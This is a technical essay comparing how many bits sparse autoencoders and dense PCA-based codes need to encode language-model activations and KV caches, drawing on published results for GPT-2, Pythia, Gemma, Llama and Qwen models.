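The loss arises because rounding each coordinate separately confines the error to a cube, while the best codes confine it to a region closer to a ball. In many dimensions, a cube has 1.42 times the average squared error of a ball with the same volume, and offsetting this takes ½ log₂ 1.42, or 0.255, extra bits per coordinate. For 768 coordinates, this adds 196 bits per token, which raises the 1,473 bits to about 1,669 (own calculation).

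WaterSIC (Lifar et al.) compresses a model's weights using the covariance of the activations they multiply. The paper shows that GPTQ, a popular method that gives every column of the weight matrix the same rate, can fall arbitrarily far short of the theoretical limit. WaterSIC varies the rate across columns and stays within 0.255 bits of the limit for any covariance, assuming Gaussian weights and a fine quantization grid.

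PCA can't be used directly to compress a weight matrix, because the receiver would also need the components, which take about as much data to describe as the matrix itself. Activations don't have this problem, because one set of components serves every token. For GPT-2, the components form a 768 × 768 matrix, which takes 9.4 million bits at 16 bits per number, or 9.4 bits per token over a million tokens. The SAE's dictionary is about 33 times as large (own calculation).

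### A dense code for image tokens

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a complete code of this kind, called RDTok, in *Query-Independent Variable-Rate Visual Token Coding*. RDTok compresses the vectors that the vision-language model Qwen3-VL produces for the parts of an image. Each vector has 2,560 numbers, or 40,960 bits at 16 bits per number.

RDTok rotates each vector to its principal components, keeps the first 512 and divides the bits among them by reverse water-filling. With 256 bits per vector, only 153 of the 512 components receive any bits, averaging 1.7 each. The receiver sets the rest to their average values. With 1,024 bits per vector, all 512 components receive some.

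The code also varies the number of bits from one vector to the next. For each vector, it measures the error at 17 different sizes, from 0 to 1,024 bits, and then finds the division of the total budget that gives the lowest error for the whole image. Telling the receiver which size each vector has takes about 4 bits. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested RDTok on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, and compared it with two other ways of dividing the same total among the vectors. One gives every vector an equal share, and the other applies the water-filling formula across vectors. These are the results for the larger of two models, which answers 76.7% of the questions correctly without compression:

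| Average bits per vector | Equal bits | Water-filling formula | Measured errors (RDTok) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 60.1% | 63.2% | 70.5% |
| 384 | 70.5% | 71.5% | 75.3% |
| 512 | 76.0% | 74.3% | 76.4% |

At 512 bits, the vectors are one-eightieth of their original size. The larger model loses almost no accuracy, while the smaller model's accuracy drops from 75.3% to 69.8%.

Using the formula to divide the budget across vectors did little better than giving each vector equal bits, and at 512 bits it did worse. The formula relies on each additional step of bits removing less error than the one before, but this held for only 59.6% of the measured steps. All three columns use the formula within each vector, so they differ only in how they divide bits between vectors. Even so, the results show that an allocation based on measured errors can be considerably better than one calculated from variances,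 so the best dense code for real activations may be shorter than the formula suggests.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues found a limitation of squared error that applies to both sparse and dense codes, though they did not compare RDTok with an SAE. When they added errors with the same total squared size but different shapes, the effect on the model's output varied by a factor of 2.9 to 14. The damage was greatest when the error fell on the largest vectors or along the leading principal components.

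### GPT-2 at 7% error

The 1,473 bits calculated above are the Gaussian bound for activations that vary equally in all 768 directions. This is the worst case for a dense code, because no other spectrum with the same total variance needs more bits. The SAE needs between 1,102 and 1,405 bits, depending on how the sender lists the active latents. That is 5% to 25% fewer bits than the worst-case dense code, compared with a nearly fourfold advantage over 5,376 bits.

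Real spectra are uneven, which makes the dense code shorter. The table shows how much shorter it would be if the leading quarter of the components, 192 of the 768, held various shares of the variance. It assumes equal variances within that quarter and within the rest, and any further unevenness would lower the figures (own calculation):

| Share of variance in the leading 192 components | Gaussian bound, bits per token | With simple rounding, at most |
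|---|---|---|
| 25% (all directions equal) | 1,473 | 1,669 |
| 80% | 1,085 | 1,281 |
| 90% | 813 | 1,009 |
| 96% | 480 | 529 |

The Gaussian bound drops below the SAE's 1,102 bits once the leading quarter holds about 79% of the variance. A dense code with simple rounding does so at about 87%. Zhang, Wu and colleagues measured 96% for keys, so neither share would be surprising. But those keys came from other models, and this SAE reconstructs a different kind of activation, so the last row only illustrates the effect of an uneven spectrum. The comparison depends on the spectrum of GPT-2's own activations at this layer.

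The 96% row also shows how many bits a plain low-rank code wastes. Sending the 192 leading coefficients at 7 bits each would take 1,344 bits and leave an error of about 4%, while 480 bits are enough if an error of 7% is acceptable.

The SAE's 1,102 bits aren't its minimum either, so a fair contest would optimise both codes before comparing them.

Almost all the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B's activations lies in one component. A dense code could therefore reach a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 7% with about 2 bits per token (own calculation), so comparing sparse and dense codes at the same FVU would not be very informative for this model.

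### How was the 93% measured?

If all coordinates have equal variance, each doubling of the allowed error shortens the dense code by 384 bits, or half a bit per coordinate, so the result depends on the SAE's exact error. Bloom (2024) published the SAE as part of a set in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* and reports that it explains 92.57% of the variance at this layer. The error is therefore closer to 7.4% than 7%, and the equal-variance bound is about 1,440 bits (own calculation).

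The FVU in the Gaussian bound is the mean squared error divided by the overall variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Some software instead divides each token's squared error by its squared distance from the mean and averages the ratios, which can give a very different answer. For example, if two tokens have squared distances of 100 and 1 and squared errors of 1 and 0.5, dividing the averages gives 1.5%, but averaging the ratios gives 25.5% (own calculation). Bloom's training report, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, describes dividing the averages, as the bound requires.

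A reader who tried to reproduce the figures noticed that Bloom's code had not subtracted the mean activation before calculating the variance. This overstates the variance and so understates the unexplained fraction. For example, if the mean's squared length were equal to the true variance, a reported unexplained fraction of 7% would really be 14%. Bloom acknowledged the mistake, repeated the calculation with the mean removed and got very similar results, so it doesn't seem to have mattered much here.

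The length of the texts mattered more. Bloom trained and tested the SAEs on passages of 128 tokens, while the reader had tested them on passages of any length, where the SAE for the neighbouring layer 7 explained 86% of the variance instead of 93%. When the reader switched to 128 tokens, the results matched Bloom's.

The 93% figure therefore applies to short passages. On longer passages, the reader measured a 14% error, and the equal-variance bound at that error is 1,089 bits. The layer-7 SAE had about 59 active latents on those passages, which take about 1,010 bits to send (own calculation, with 7-bit coefficients and the exact support count). The SAE would therefore use about 7% fewer bits than the worst-case dense code, and a slightly uneven spectrum would erase that difference.

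## How should the error a sparse autoencoder leaves behind be charged?

The GPT-2 comparison so far holds the dense code to the same 7% error as the SAE and ignores the residual. This is one of two fair treatments, and Ayonrinde and colleagues use it to choose between SAEs. The other is to choose a smaller error and count the extra bits each code needs to reach it, as the residual term in *Structuring Sparsity* does.

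The first treatment needs no assumptions about how to encode a residual, but it works only if both codes can reach the chosen error without sending one. The second works for any two codes, but the result depends on how well the sender encodes the residual.

### From 7% error to 1%

Suppose the SAE's residual is Gaussian with equal variance in all 768 directions, which is the most expensive case. Reducing the error from 7% to 1% then takes ½ log₂ 7, or 1.40 bits per coordinate, which is 1,078 bits per token. The dense code needs the same 1,078 bits to go from 7% to 1%, so the gap between the two codes doesn't change (own calculation, with equal variance in the activations too):

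| Error | SAE, bits per token | Dense code, bits per token | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1,102 | 1,473 | 371 |
| 1% | 2,180 | 2,551 | 371 |

However, the gap falls from 25% to 15% of the dense code's total. Almost half of the SAE's message at 1% error is a dense correction. At still lower errors, both messages consist mostly of such corrections, so the choice of code matters less.

With simple rounding, the gap does change, from 567 bits at 7% error to 371 at 1% (own calculation). The dense code incurs the 196-bit rounding penalty at both errors, but the SAE incurs it only when the sender rounds a residual.

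Counting the residual also shows when an extra latent shortens the total message. With 65 latents active, one more adds about 16 bits. To save that much on the residual, it has to remove at least 2.8% of the remaining error, for example by lowering it from 7% to 6.8% (own calculation). If it removes less, correcting the error directly takes fewer bits.

### When the spectrum is uneven

The residual has a spectrum of its own, which need not match that of the activations. The next table assumes that the leading quarter of the components holds 90% of the activations' variance, and compares two possible residuals (own calculation):

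| Shape of the SAE's residual | Dense code at 7% | SAE at 7% | Dense code at 1% | SAE at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal variance in every direction | 813 | 1,102 | 1,891 | 2,180 |
| Same spectrum as the activations | 813 | 1,102 | 1,891 | 1,524 |

In the first row, the dense code is 289 bits shorter at both errors. In the second, it is 289 bits shorter at 7% but 367 bits longer at 1%. The SAE in the second row has already reconstructed 93% of the variance in weak and strong directions alike, so correcting its residual takes far fewer bits. A comparison at 7% does not reflect this because it measures only the total error.

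Once the target error is low enough that every direction receives bits in both codes, the gap settles at a fixed value:

gap = ½ Σ log₂(λᵢ/μᵢ) − the SAE's message

Here λᵢ is the variance of the activations along their i-th principal component, and μᵢ is the variance of the residual along its own i-th principal component (own calculation). Above that point, reverse water-filling assigns no bits to some directions, and the gap can change with the target.

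The first row is probably closer to what SAEs do. Training minimises total squared error, so it rewards an SAE most for reconstructing the high-variance directions. An extreme case is Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B, which missed a third of the variance outside the first component. Published SAE results usually include only the total error, which isn't enough to tell which row applies.

### The error floor

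Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that making an SAE wider may not eliminate its error, though they had expected a large enough SAE to reconstruct its input perfectly. They fitted a power law to the error of SAEs of different widths, and the fit improved substantially when they added a constant. This constant is the floor that the fitted error approaches as width increases.

The error floor is lower when more latents are active. For GPT-4, it is about 20% of the variance with 32 active latents and 17% with 256 under their formula (own calculation from their coefficients). If the formula holds, no dictionary with 256 or fewer active latents could reduce the error to 7%, so a comparison at 7% would have to include a code for the residual.

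Gao and colleagues suggested that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, possibly including pure noise. To see how SAEs handle noise, they trained SAEs with 32 active latents on random Gaussian vectors of 768 numbers. The error was proportional to the SAE's width raised to the power −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for GPT-2's activations.

Doubling the dictionary adds one bit per active latent, or 32 bits per token. By these exponents, it also removes 2.7% of the error on the Gaussian data and about 16% on GPT-2's activations. A dense correction would need 15 bits to achieve the same reduction on the Gaussian data and 100 bits on GPT-2's activations (own calculation, assuming 32 active latents, an equal-variance residual and a dictionary shared over many tokens). Widening the dictionary therefore saves bits on real activations, at least until the error nears the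 floor, but on noise it adds more bits than it saves.

The floor is an extrapolation beyond the widths anyone has trained. A similar fit for one layer of Gemma 2 9B gives a floor of 18.6%. Shi and colleagues point out that the floor describes the fitted curve and doesn't prove that every method must leave that much error.

### How much of the error is predictable?

Researchers call the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct *dark matter*. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how much of it a linear regression can predict from the original activation. They studied 329 public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 passages of 1,024 tokens. After they dropped the first 200 positions of each passage, which are easier to reconstruct, about 247,000 activations remained. They fit the regressions on 150,000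 of these and tested them on the rest.

The regressions predicted the size of the error well, explaining 70% to 95% of the variance in its squared length. They predicted the error vector itself less well, with scores of 15% to 72% that were lower for wider SAEs and those with a higher L0. Each of these scores is an equally weighted average over all coordinates, so, as Shi and colleagues note, it isn't necessarily the share of the total error that a regression explains.

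Engels and colleagues call the predicted part of the vector *linear error* and the remainder *nonlinear error*. As the dictionary grew with L0 fixed, nonlinear error in the middle layers of both Gemma models remained a roughly constant share of the activations' variance. Almost all the improvement there came from a reduction in linear error. In the other layers they examined, nonlinear error also shrank somewhat.

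Three tests suggest that the two parts differ in more than name:

- **Predicting the length.** If a vector is a sum of on/off features at right angles, a linear function of the vector gives its squared length exactly. The squared length of whole activations was almost perfectly predictable. That of the nonlinear error was much less predictable than that of the linear error, which suggests that it contains fewer such features.
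- **Training new SAEs.** Engels and colleagues trained one SAE on each part of the error from a Gemma 2 9B SAE with 16,000 latents. The SAE for the linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one for the nonlinear error left 59%. The latents of the first were also about five percentage points easier to interpret on an automated test.
- **Restoring each part.** Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

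The first two tests distinguish the parts, though the difference between 54% and 59% is small. The third test shows that neither part is harmless noise.

Engels and colleagues propose that the linear error consists mostly of features the SAE hasn't learned, along with dense structure, while the nonlinear error consists mostly of mistakes the SAE introduces. They tested this on artificial activations, made by adding known errors to an SAE's reconstructions. Their estimates of the dense noise and the introduced noise correlated at 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts they had added.

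The same method failed on sums of random directions. When features were removed and no noise was added, the nonlinear error should have been zero, but it followed a parabola that peaked when about half of the features were missing.

Missing features can explain the parabola. Suppose they carry a fraction f of the activation's variance and overlap evenly with the learned features in every direction. A linear regression can't separate the two sets, so its best prediction of the error is f times the activation. The part it fails to predict is f × (1 − f) of the activation's variance, and this is counted as "nonlinear" error even though every missing feature is linear (own calculation).

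For the Gemma SAE with 16,000 latents, the fitted curve gives a total error of about 31%, so missing features alone could produce a nonlinear error of 21%. The measured nonlinear error was about half the total, or roughly 15%. The model's features evidently overlap less evenly than random ones, but missing features could still account for much of the nonlinear error.

### Predictable does not mean free

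The bit count should include the linear error, because the fixed matrix that predicts this error has to be multiplied by the activation, which the receiver doesn't have. For example, if a PCA code keeps 64 of GPT-2's 768 components, the residual is an exact linear function of the activation, so a regression would predict it perfectly. The receiver still can't reconstruct it without the other 704 coefficients.

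The receiver has the SAE's reconstruction, and Engels and colleagues found that the reconstruction explains 50% of the variance in the nonlinear error. They caution that this may be misleading, because the nonlinear error is partly a function of the reconstruction. To save bits, the reconstruction would have to predict the whole error. A well-trained SAE leaves little opportunity for that, because if a linear correction to the reconstruction reduced the error, training could have built that correction into the decoder.

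SAE outputs from earlier parts of the network explained 6% to 10% of the total error. This would help a sender who transmits several layers, because the receiver would already have the earlier codes and could use them without being sent any more bits.

Knowing the size of each token's error can save bits even when the error's direction is unknown. Engels and colleagues found that wide SAEs do badly on mostly the same tokens as narrow ones. If half the tokens have an error of 2% and half have 12%, the average is 7%, but correcting every token to 1% takes an average of 880 bits per token, compared with 1,078 if every token has a 7% error (own calculation). The sender needs only a few bits to tell the receiver how large a correction to expect. A dense code can also vary its bits by token, so this saving isn't necessarily an advantage for the SAE.

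The linear error could also be cheap to send if it lies in only a few directions. A low-rank code could then transmit a coefficient for each direction, with no support. Suppose half of the GPT-2 SAE's 7% error lies in a limited number of directions and the other half is spread evenly. Reducing the total to 4% would take the following number of bits (own calculation, for a Gaussian residual):

| Directions containing half of the error | Bits per token |
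|---|---|
| 20 | 26 |
| 100 | 102 |
| 300 | 207 |
| 768 (no concentration) | 310 |

With 20 directions, the correction takes fewer bits than two extra latents. Engels and colleagues suggest adding "low-rank dense side channels" to SAEs, but they don't report how many directions the linear error occupies. Their regression can use as many directions as the activation has dimensions, so a high score doesn't show that a few directions would be enough.

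### What is the residual made of?

Each explanation of the residual implies a different way to reduce the bit count. A better encoder would add no bits of its own, since the receiver never needs the encoder. Engels and colleagues kept the decoders of several Gemma SAEs and replaced their encoders with gradient pursuit, a slower search for the best latents to activate. With the same number of active latents, the total error fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear error barely changed. In the GPT-2 example, a relative reduction of that size would save 17 to 28 bits per token (own calculation). Poor selection of latents therefore seems to account for only a small part of the error.

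Rare features that the SAE hasn't learned are a more promising explanation. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on the residual of an existing one, using text from a single domain. The second SAE had 1,024 latents, about five of them active per token, and it increased the explained variance in all six tests. The largest gain was on Russian text in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 45.5% to 72.5%, while results on general text changed by less than 1%.

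Encoding five active latents out of 1,024 takes about 78 bits per token, including 7-bit coefficients. On chemistry text in Llama 3.1 8B, these latents raised the explained variance from 55.1% to 70.2%. A dense correction would need about 1,200 bits per token for the same gain if the residual's variance were equal in every direction (own calculation). The true dense figure is certainly lower, because real spectra are uneven. Some of the new latents may also be active on nearly every chemistry token, and a dense code fitted to chemistry text could capture those in few bits. Even so, part of this residual appears to be sparse and to need few bits.

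*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) trained whole SAEs on layer 20 of the two Gemma 2 models, using medical questions and answers. At the same L0, these SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance than the general-purpose Gemma SAEs. The remaining error was also less linearly predictable, as one would expect if training on medical text had filled in missing features.

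The nonlinear error complicates this account. O'Neill and colleagues describe the residual as smaller but more purely nonlinear, and report a higher nonlinear error than for the general-purpose SAEs. They measure this error as a share of the activation's variance, so the nonlinear part grew even though the total error shrank. Learning missing features shouldn't by itself increase the nonlinear error.

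Neither domain study included a dense code. Medical text probably varies in fewer ways than general text, so principal components fitted to it should need fewer bits too. The studies show that an SAE's error depends heavily on its training data, but they don't show that training on one domain favors sparse codes over dense ones.

Gao and colleagues proposed *dense structure* as an explanation for the floor. Their GPT-2 SAEs give some direct evidence for this. The two densest latents always tracked the token's position in the text, and were active on about 40% and 35% of tokens. Both looked as though they would have been active more often without the limit on active latents. If so, their weaker values ended up in the residual. A dense code could send such quantities in a few coefficients. But if the dense part is noise spread over every direction, it adds about the same number of bits to both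 codes and has little effect on which is shorter.

*Curved features* could also leave an error that is hard to remove. A feature such as the day of the week may trace a circle, which an SAE can only approximate with straight directions. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared 844 SAEs across all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The geometry of a layer's activations was a better predictor than the layer's depth alone of how quickly the error fell with dictionary width. Only a few layers had enough dictionary widths to estimate an error floor. Among those layers, the floor was higher where the activations had more intrinsic dimensions and stronger curvature.

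Layers differ in many ways besides their geometry, so Zaher and colleagues also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces, varying dimension and curvature independently. Dimension determined how quickly error fell as dictionaries widened, and curvature determined the error left at the largest width. This supports curvature as a possible cause of the error floor, but doesn't show how much of a language model's floor it explains.

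Curved features may also prevent an SAE from learning rare features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, showed that an SAE can keep reducing its loss on a circle by covering it with dozens of latents, each active on a short arc. If covering a common feature more finely reduces the loss enough, the SAE will use most new latents for that. In one simulation with a single such feature, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features. When the artificial features also varied in strength, the SAEs stopped adding latents early, and Michaud and colleagues do not settle which case describes real networks.

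When 24 equally common latents cover a circle, choosing one takes 4.6 bits, the same as sending an angle rounded to 24 values (own calculation). The extra latents mainly enlarge the dictionary, which matters little for a large dataset. The larger loss is that those latents could have represented rare features, which the sender must instead encode as part of the residual.

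## What have direct comparisons with dense codes found?

Delisle and Tan made the most direct comparison, testing SAEs against two kinds of PCA on the middle layers of nine language models. They first had to deal with *massive activations*, the enormous values behind the misleading Qwen-2.5-7B figures described earlier. In GPT-2 these values occur mostly at the first token of a text. The first principal component (PC1) holds 97% of the variance when that token is included, but without it the leading component holds only 4%.

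PC1 dominates the FVU, which weights each direction by its variance. If PC1 holds a share w of the variance, then

total FVU = w × (FVU along PC1) + (1 − w) × (FVU outside PC1)

On GPT-2, an SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, so its total FVU is only 0.44% even though it misses 14% of the variance outside PC1. A PCA code that kept PC1 and the next 64 components would also have a low total FVU, 1.7%, while missing 54% of the variance outside PC1 (own calculation).

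Delisle and Tan therefore measured the error only outside PC1. They also trained a *bypass* SAE on activations with the PC1 component subtracted, then added that component back to the reconstructions. This frees latents for other uses. On GPT-2's massive-activation tokens, a standard SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active latents for directions partly aligned with PC1.

The table gives the share of variance outside PC1 that each code leaves unexplained with 64 coefficients. Fixed PCA uses the 64 components after PC1 for every token, while per-token PCA uses the 64 components with the largest coefficients for each token.

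| Model | Fixed PCA | Per-token PCA | Standard SAE | Bypass SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54.5% | 36.2% | 14.1% | 13.8% |
| Pythia-70M | 33.6% | 21.1% | 11.6% | 11.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 43.9% | 30.4% | 15.1% | 15.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 66.0% | 52.8% | 22.9% | 22.6% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 74.5% | 63.9% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.3% | 58.5% | 24.7% | 23.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59.5% | 47.2% | 31.6% | 21.2% |
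| Gemma-2-2B | 52.3% | 42.6% | 20.7% | 20.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.2% | 43.5% | 21.0% | 20.8% |

The SAEs do much better than the dense codes on every model. If anything, the setup slightly disadvantages the standard SAE, which has to represent PC1 with its 64 latents, while the bypass SAE has a separate coefficient for it. But the table leaves out the bits needed to specify which latents are active, and this omission favors the SAEs.

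### The GPT-2 row in bits

Fixed PCA needs no bits for the support, while the SAEs need the 444 bits calculated earlier. Per-token PCA needs about 313 bits to specify which 64 of the other 767 components it kept. At 7 bits per coefficient, ignoring the sign that PCA coefficients need, the SAEs' 444 bits could encode coefficients for 63 more principal components.

Delisle and Tan don't publish the full spectrum, so 127 components could miss anywhere from 10% to 50% of the variance. If the variances fall as a power of their rank, a common rough shape for a spectrum, the components would miss about 43% (own calculation, fitted to the fixed-PCA figure). A low-rank code would then still do far worse than the SAE with the same number of bits.

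However, a low-rank code is a poor dense code. The last column below gives the most bits that the Gaussian bound could require at each error (own calculation):

| Code | Variance missed | Coefficients, bits | Support, bits | Total, bits | Gaussian bound, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed PCA | 54.5% | 448 | 0 | 448 | 151 |
| Per-token PCA | 36.2% | 448 | 313 | 761 | 377 |
| Standard SAE | 14.1% | 448 | 444 | 892 | 897 |
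| Bypass SAE | 13.8% | 448 | 444 | 892 | 911 |

Fixed PCA misses 54.5% of the variance outside PC1, so the first 64 components after PC1 hold the other 45.5%. The ceilings use only this fact about the spectrum and assume that the variance is equal within those 64 components and equal within the remaining 703. Any other spectrum with the same 45.5% share needs fewer bits. The table leaves out PC1's coefficient, which takes about 9 bits in every code except the standard SAE.

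Both PCA codes use at least twice as many bits as a good dense code would need for the same error. Per-token PCA does much better than fixed PCA in the published table, but choosing components after seeing the token helps even when the data has no structure. For example, with 767 independent Gaussian coordinates of equal variance, the 64 largest in magnitude for each token hold about 39% of the variance, while a fixed set of 64 holds 8% (own calculation).

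The SAEs need far fewer bits than PCA but only slightly fewer than the ceiling, and the true bound is probably lower. With the power-law spectrum, the bound would be about 819 bits at the standard SAE's error, 8% less than the SAE needs. But the SAE may need fewer than 7 bits per coefficient. At 5 bits, its total would be 764 (own calculation, assuming that the coarser rounding adds little error).

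For the two smaller Pythia models, the Gaussian bound for the dense code is below the bypass SAE's total. For Pythia-70M, the SAE takes 855 bits and the bound is at most 567. Simple rounding would raise the dense total to about 697 bits, which is still less than the SAE takes even with 5-bit coefficients. For Pythia-160M, the SAE takes 892 bits and the bound is at most 766, but simple rounding would make the dense code longer than the SAE's.

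For the six larger models, the ceiling is too high to show which code is shorter. It ranges from about 1,760 to 3,410 bits, while the SAEs take around 1,000. For Llama-3.1-8B, a power-law spectrum would put the dense code at about 2,550 bits, well above the SAE's 1,048, but this estimate extrapolates from a single measured point to more than 4,000 components. If the spectrum has a thinner tail, the dense code could need far fewer bits. The dictionary also adds more to the SAE's total at this size, about 215 bits per token for Llama compared with 8 for GPT-2, when spread over the 5 million activations used for training (own calculation, at 16 bits per number).

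### Fewer active latents favor the sparse code

Delisle and Tan also trained GPT-2 SAEs with 32 and 128 active latents, in a separate set of runs with ten random initializations. Their purpose was to study how stable the latents are, but the errors they report make it possible to follow the comparison as the SAE gets denser (own calculation, with 7-bit coefficients and the fixed-PCA figure from the first experiment):

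| Active latents | Variance missed | SAE, bits | Gaussian bound, at most | Gaussian bound, power-law spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 18.3% | 477 | 753 | 675 |
| 64 | 14.9% | 892 | 868 | 790 |
| 128 | 11.3% | 1,659 | 1,019 | 941 |

With 32 active latents, the SAE's code is about 30% shorter than the power-law estimate for the dense code. With 128, it is longer than the dense code could be under any spectrum, even if the SAE's coefficients were reduced to 5 bits. Doubling the number of active latents from 32 to 64 adds 415 bits, but a dense correction of about 115 bits would remove as much error.

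At 14.9% error, an SAE with 32 active latents and a dense correction may therefore be a shorter code than either the 64-latent SAE or PCA. It would take about 592 bits, assuming an ideal code for the correction, which is well below both the 64-latent SAE and the power-law estimate for a purely dense code. Nobody has built this combination for these activations, and the dense code could still be shorter if the spectrum is steeper than the power law. Even so, this is the best evidence here that GPT-2's activations contain structure that a sparse dictionary can exploit and a code based on the covariance can't.

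### Earlier comparisons with PCA and ICA

The first comparisons measured how easy the codes were to interpret, not how many bits they needed. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues tested whether the directions an SAE finds are easier to describe in words than those from other methods. They gave GPT-4 text fragments that strongly activated a direction and had it write a short description of what the fragments had in common. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the direction's activity on other fragments. The direction's score was the correlation between its predicted and real activity.

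They scored 150 directions from each method, comparing the SAE with alternatives that included PCA and *independent component analysis* (ICA). ICA looks for directions along which the data are as far from Gaussian as possible and, like PCA, finds no more directions than the space has dimensions. The SAE's latents scored far higher in the early layers of a small Pythia model, but by layer 4 ICA did about as well, and in the final layer the SAE had almost no advantage.

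A latent is active only when the input passes a threshold, whereas a principal component has a non-zero coefficient for nearly every token. This difference in sparsity alone might make latents easier to describe. Cunningham and colleagues therefore repeated the test with versions of PCA and ICA that limited the number of directions active at once to the average number of active latents in an SAE trained on the same layer. The difference in sparsity explained at most a small fraction of the SAE's advantage.

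The control matches the number of active directions, but not the bits or the error. The scores were also higher than the alternatives' scores when the dictionary had fewer latents than dimensions, so the advantage doesn't depend on an overcomplete dictionary.

ICA might also be a stronger competitor than PCA on bit count. If its coefficients are near zero on most tokens, an entropy code could encode them in few bits. Delisle and Tan's comparison doesn't include ICA, so ICA's result in layer 4 is a reason to test its bit count but doesn't show that it would use the fewest bits.

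### Sparse codes and rounding in the KV cache

Engineers compress a language model's KV cache to save memory, so they measure storage and test whether the model still works afterwards. *Lexico* replaces each key or value vector, which has 128 numbers in the models below, with a weighted sum of a few entries from a dictionary of 4,096. It chooses them with *orthogonal matching pursuit*, which repeatedly adds the entry that best matches the remaining error and then refits all the coefficients.

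Its main comparison is with KIVI, which rounds the original numbers to 4 or 2 bits. These results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on LongBench (tasks with long documents) and GSM8K (school math problems). Sizes are relative to the uncompressed cache.

| Code | LongBench size | LongBench score | GSM8K size | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 100% | 50.3 | 100% | 79.6 |
| KIVI, 4 bits | 33.2% | 49.8 | 38.2% | 78.2 |
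| Lexico, similar size | 30.6% | 50.0 | 36.9% | 76.9 |
| KIVI, 2 bits | 21.1% | 48.0 | 25.7% | 67.9 |
| Lexico, similar size | 21.4% | 48.7 | 26.1% | 75.1 |
| Lexico, smallest | 12.4% | 44.7 | 15.8% | 51.7 |

At the larger size, Lexico and KIVI perform similarly, with KIVI slightly better on math. At the smaller size, Lexico is seven points ahead on math, even though its 16-bit indices use more bits than necessary. With 16 active entries, an exact code for which entries are active would cut each vector from 400 bits to about 276 (own calculation).

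The sizes don't include the dictionary, which all users of the model share. The dictionary for this model takes about 67 MB, as much as the uncompressed cache for 512 tokens (own calculation), so leaving it out matters only for short texts.

KIVI is a weak dense code, though, because it neither rotates the vectors to their principal components nor gives more bits to the important components. Lexico's advantage is clearest near 2 bits per number, where, according to *SPECTRA*, rounding the cached numbers works much less well.

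### What random dictionaries can do

Lexico compared its trained dictionary with an SAE and, as a control, a dictionary of random directions. Each had 1,024 entries, with 32 active at once. On the training text, the error's average length was 17% of the vector's length for Lexico's dictionary, 20% for the SAE and 27% for the random directions.

The learned dictionary misses about 3% of the vectors' squared length, and the random one misses about 7%. Random directions have nothing to do with the model's features, so most of the accuracy at this setting comes from the encoder's freedom to choose a new set of 32 directions for every vector. A dense correction of about 85 bits would reduce the random dictionary's error to that of the learned one, compared with 458 bits for the sparse message itself (own calculation).

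It also takes many bits to reach that accuracy. Even if all 128 numbers had equal variance, the Gaussian bound at 3% error would be about 324 bits, plus a few to send the vector's length (own calculation). As with GPT-2, the sparse code seems to lose its advantage when many entries are active.

A good score on GSM8K shows that the compressed cache keeps what the model needs for those problems, but not that the dictionary's entries are features. *Lexico* reports that keys fall into clusters in different subspaces, even when they come from different texts. A dictionary can save space by covering these clusters, whether or not the network stores overlapping features there.

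### Dense codes that use PCA

*KV Cache Transform Coding for Compact Storage in LLM Inference* (Staniszewski and Łańcucki, 2025) introduces a much stronger dense code, called kvtc. It joins the keys from many heads and layers into one long vector, does the same for the values, and rotates each vector to its principal components. An algorithm then allocates bits to the components to minimize error, giving many of the later ones none. A standard lossless compressor then shrinks the result by a factor of about 1.23.

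At roughly 20-fold compression, Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.9 on GSM8K, against 56.8 without compression. With KIVI, it scored 52.8 at only fivefold compression. Scores fell more on harder tasks. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model dropped from 36.7 to 31.6 on a coding test at a similar compression rate.

Kvtc's twentyfold compression leaves about 102 bits for every 128 numbers. Lexico's smallest setting, with four active entries, uses 112 bits per vector (own calculation from the published sizes) and loses 28 points on GSM8K. Kvtc's dense code looks far better, but the two papers used different versions of the model and different prompts. Kvtc also exploits similarities between layers and heads, while Lexico compresses each head's vector separately. A sparse code could in principle exploit those similarities too, so the gap may come more from joint compression than from PCA.

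Kvtc is also designed to store a cache between uses, and it decompresses the cache before the model runs. Its codebook is surprisingly large for a dense code. For Llama 3.3 70B, the extra data equal 2.4% of the model's parameters, or about 1.7 billion numbers (own calculation).

*KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) uses a rotation equivalent to PCA, but assigns bits by how much an error would change the attention output rather than by the size of the error. Dense cache codes have improved considerably since *Lexico* used 2-bit rounding as a main baseline.

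Some sparse codes now also adapt their dictionaries to the text being read. One version of Lexico adds new entries whenever it reconstructs a vector badly. This raised the GSM8K score from 72.9 to 77.4, but increased the cache from 34.4% to 43.5% of its original size, because the new entries are specific to one text and users can't share them. *FAD-KV* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids that growth by overwriting entries the current text isn't using. In one example, 22.9% of 4,096 entries were unused after the model had read the prompt.

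Removing those unused entries from the index would save only about 3 bits per vector with eight active entries. Replacing them with better entries could save more. But a new entry of 128 numbers takes 2,048 bits at 16 bits each, and those bits can be spread only over later tokens in the same text (own calculation). Replacement saves bits overall if similar vectors keep appearing, which is plausible in a long chain of reasoning.

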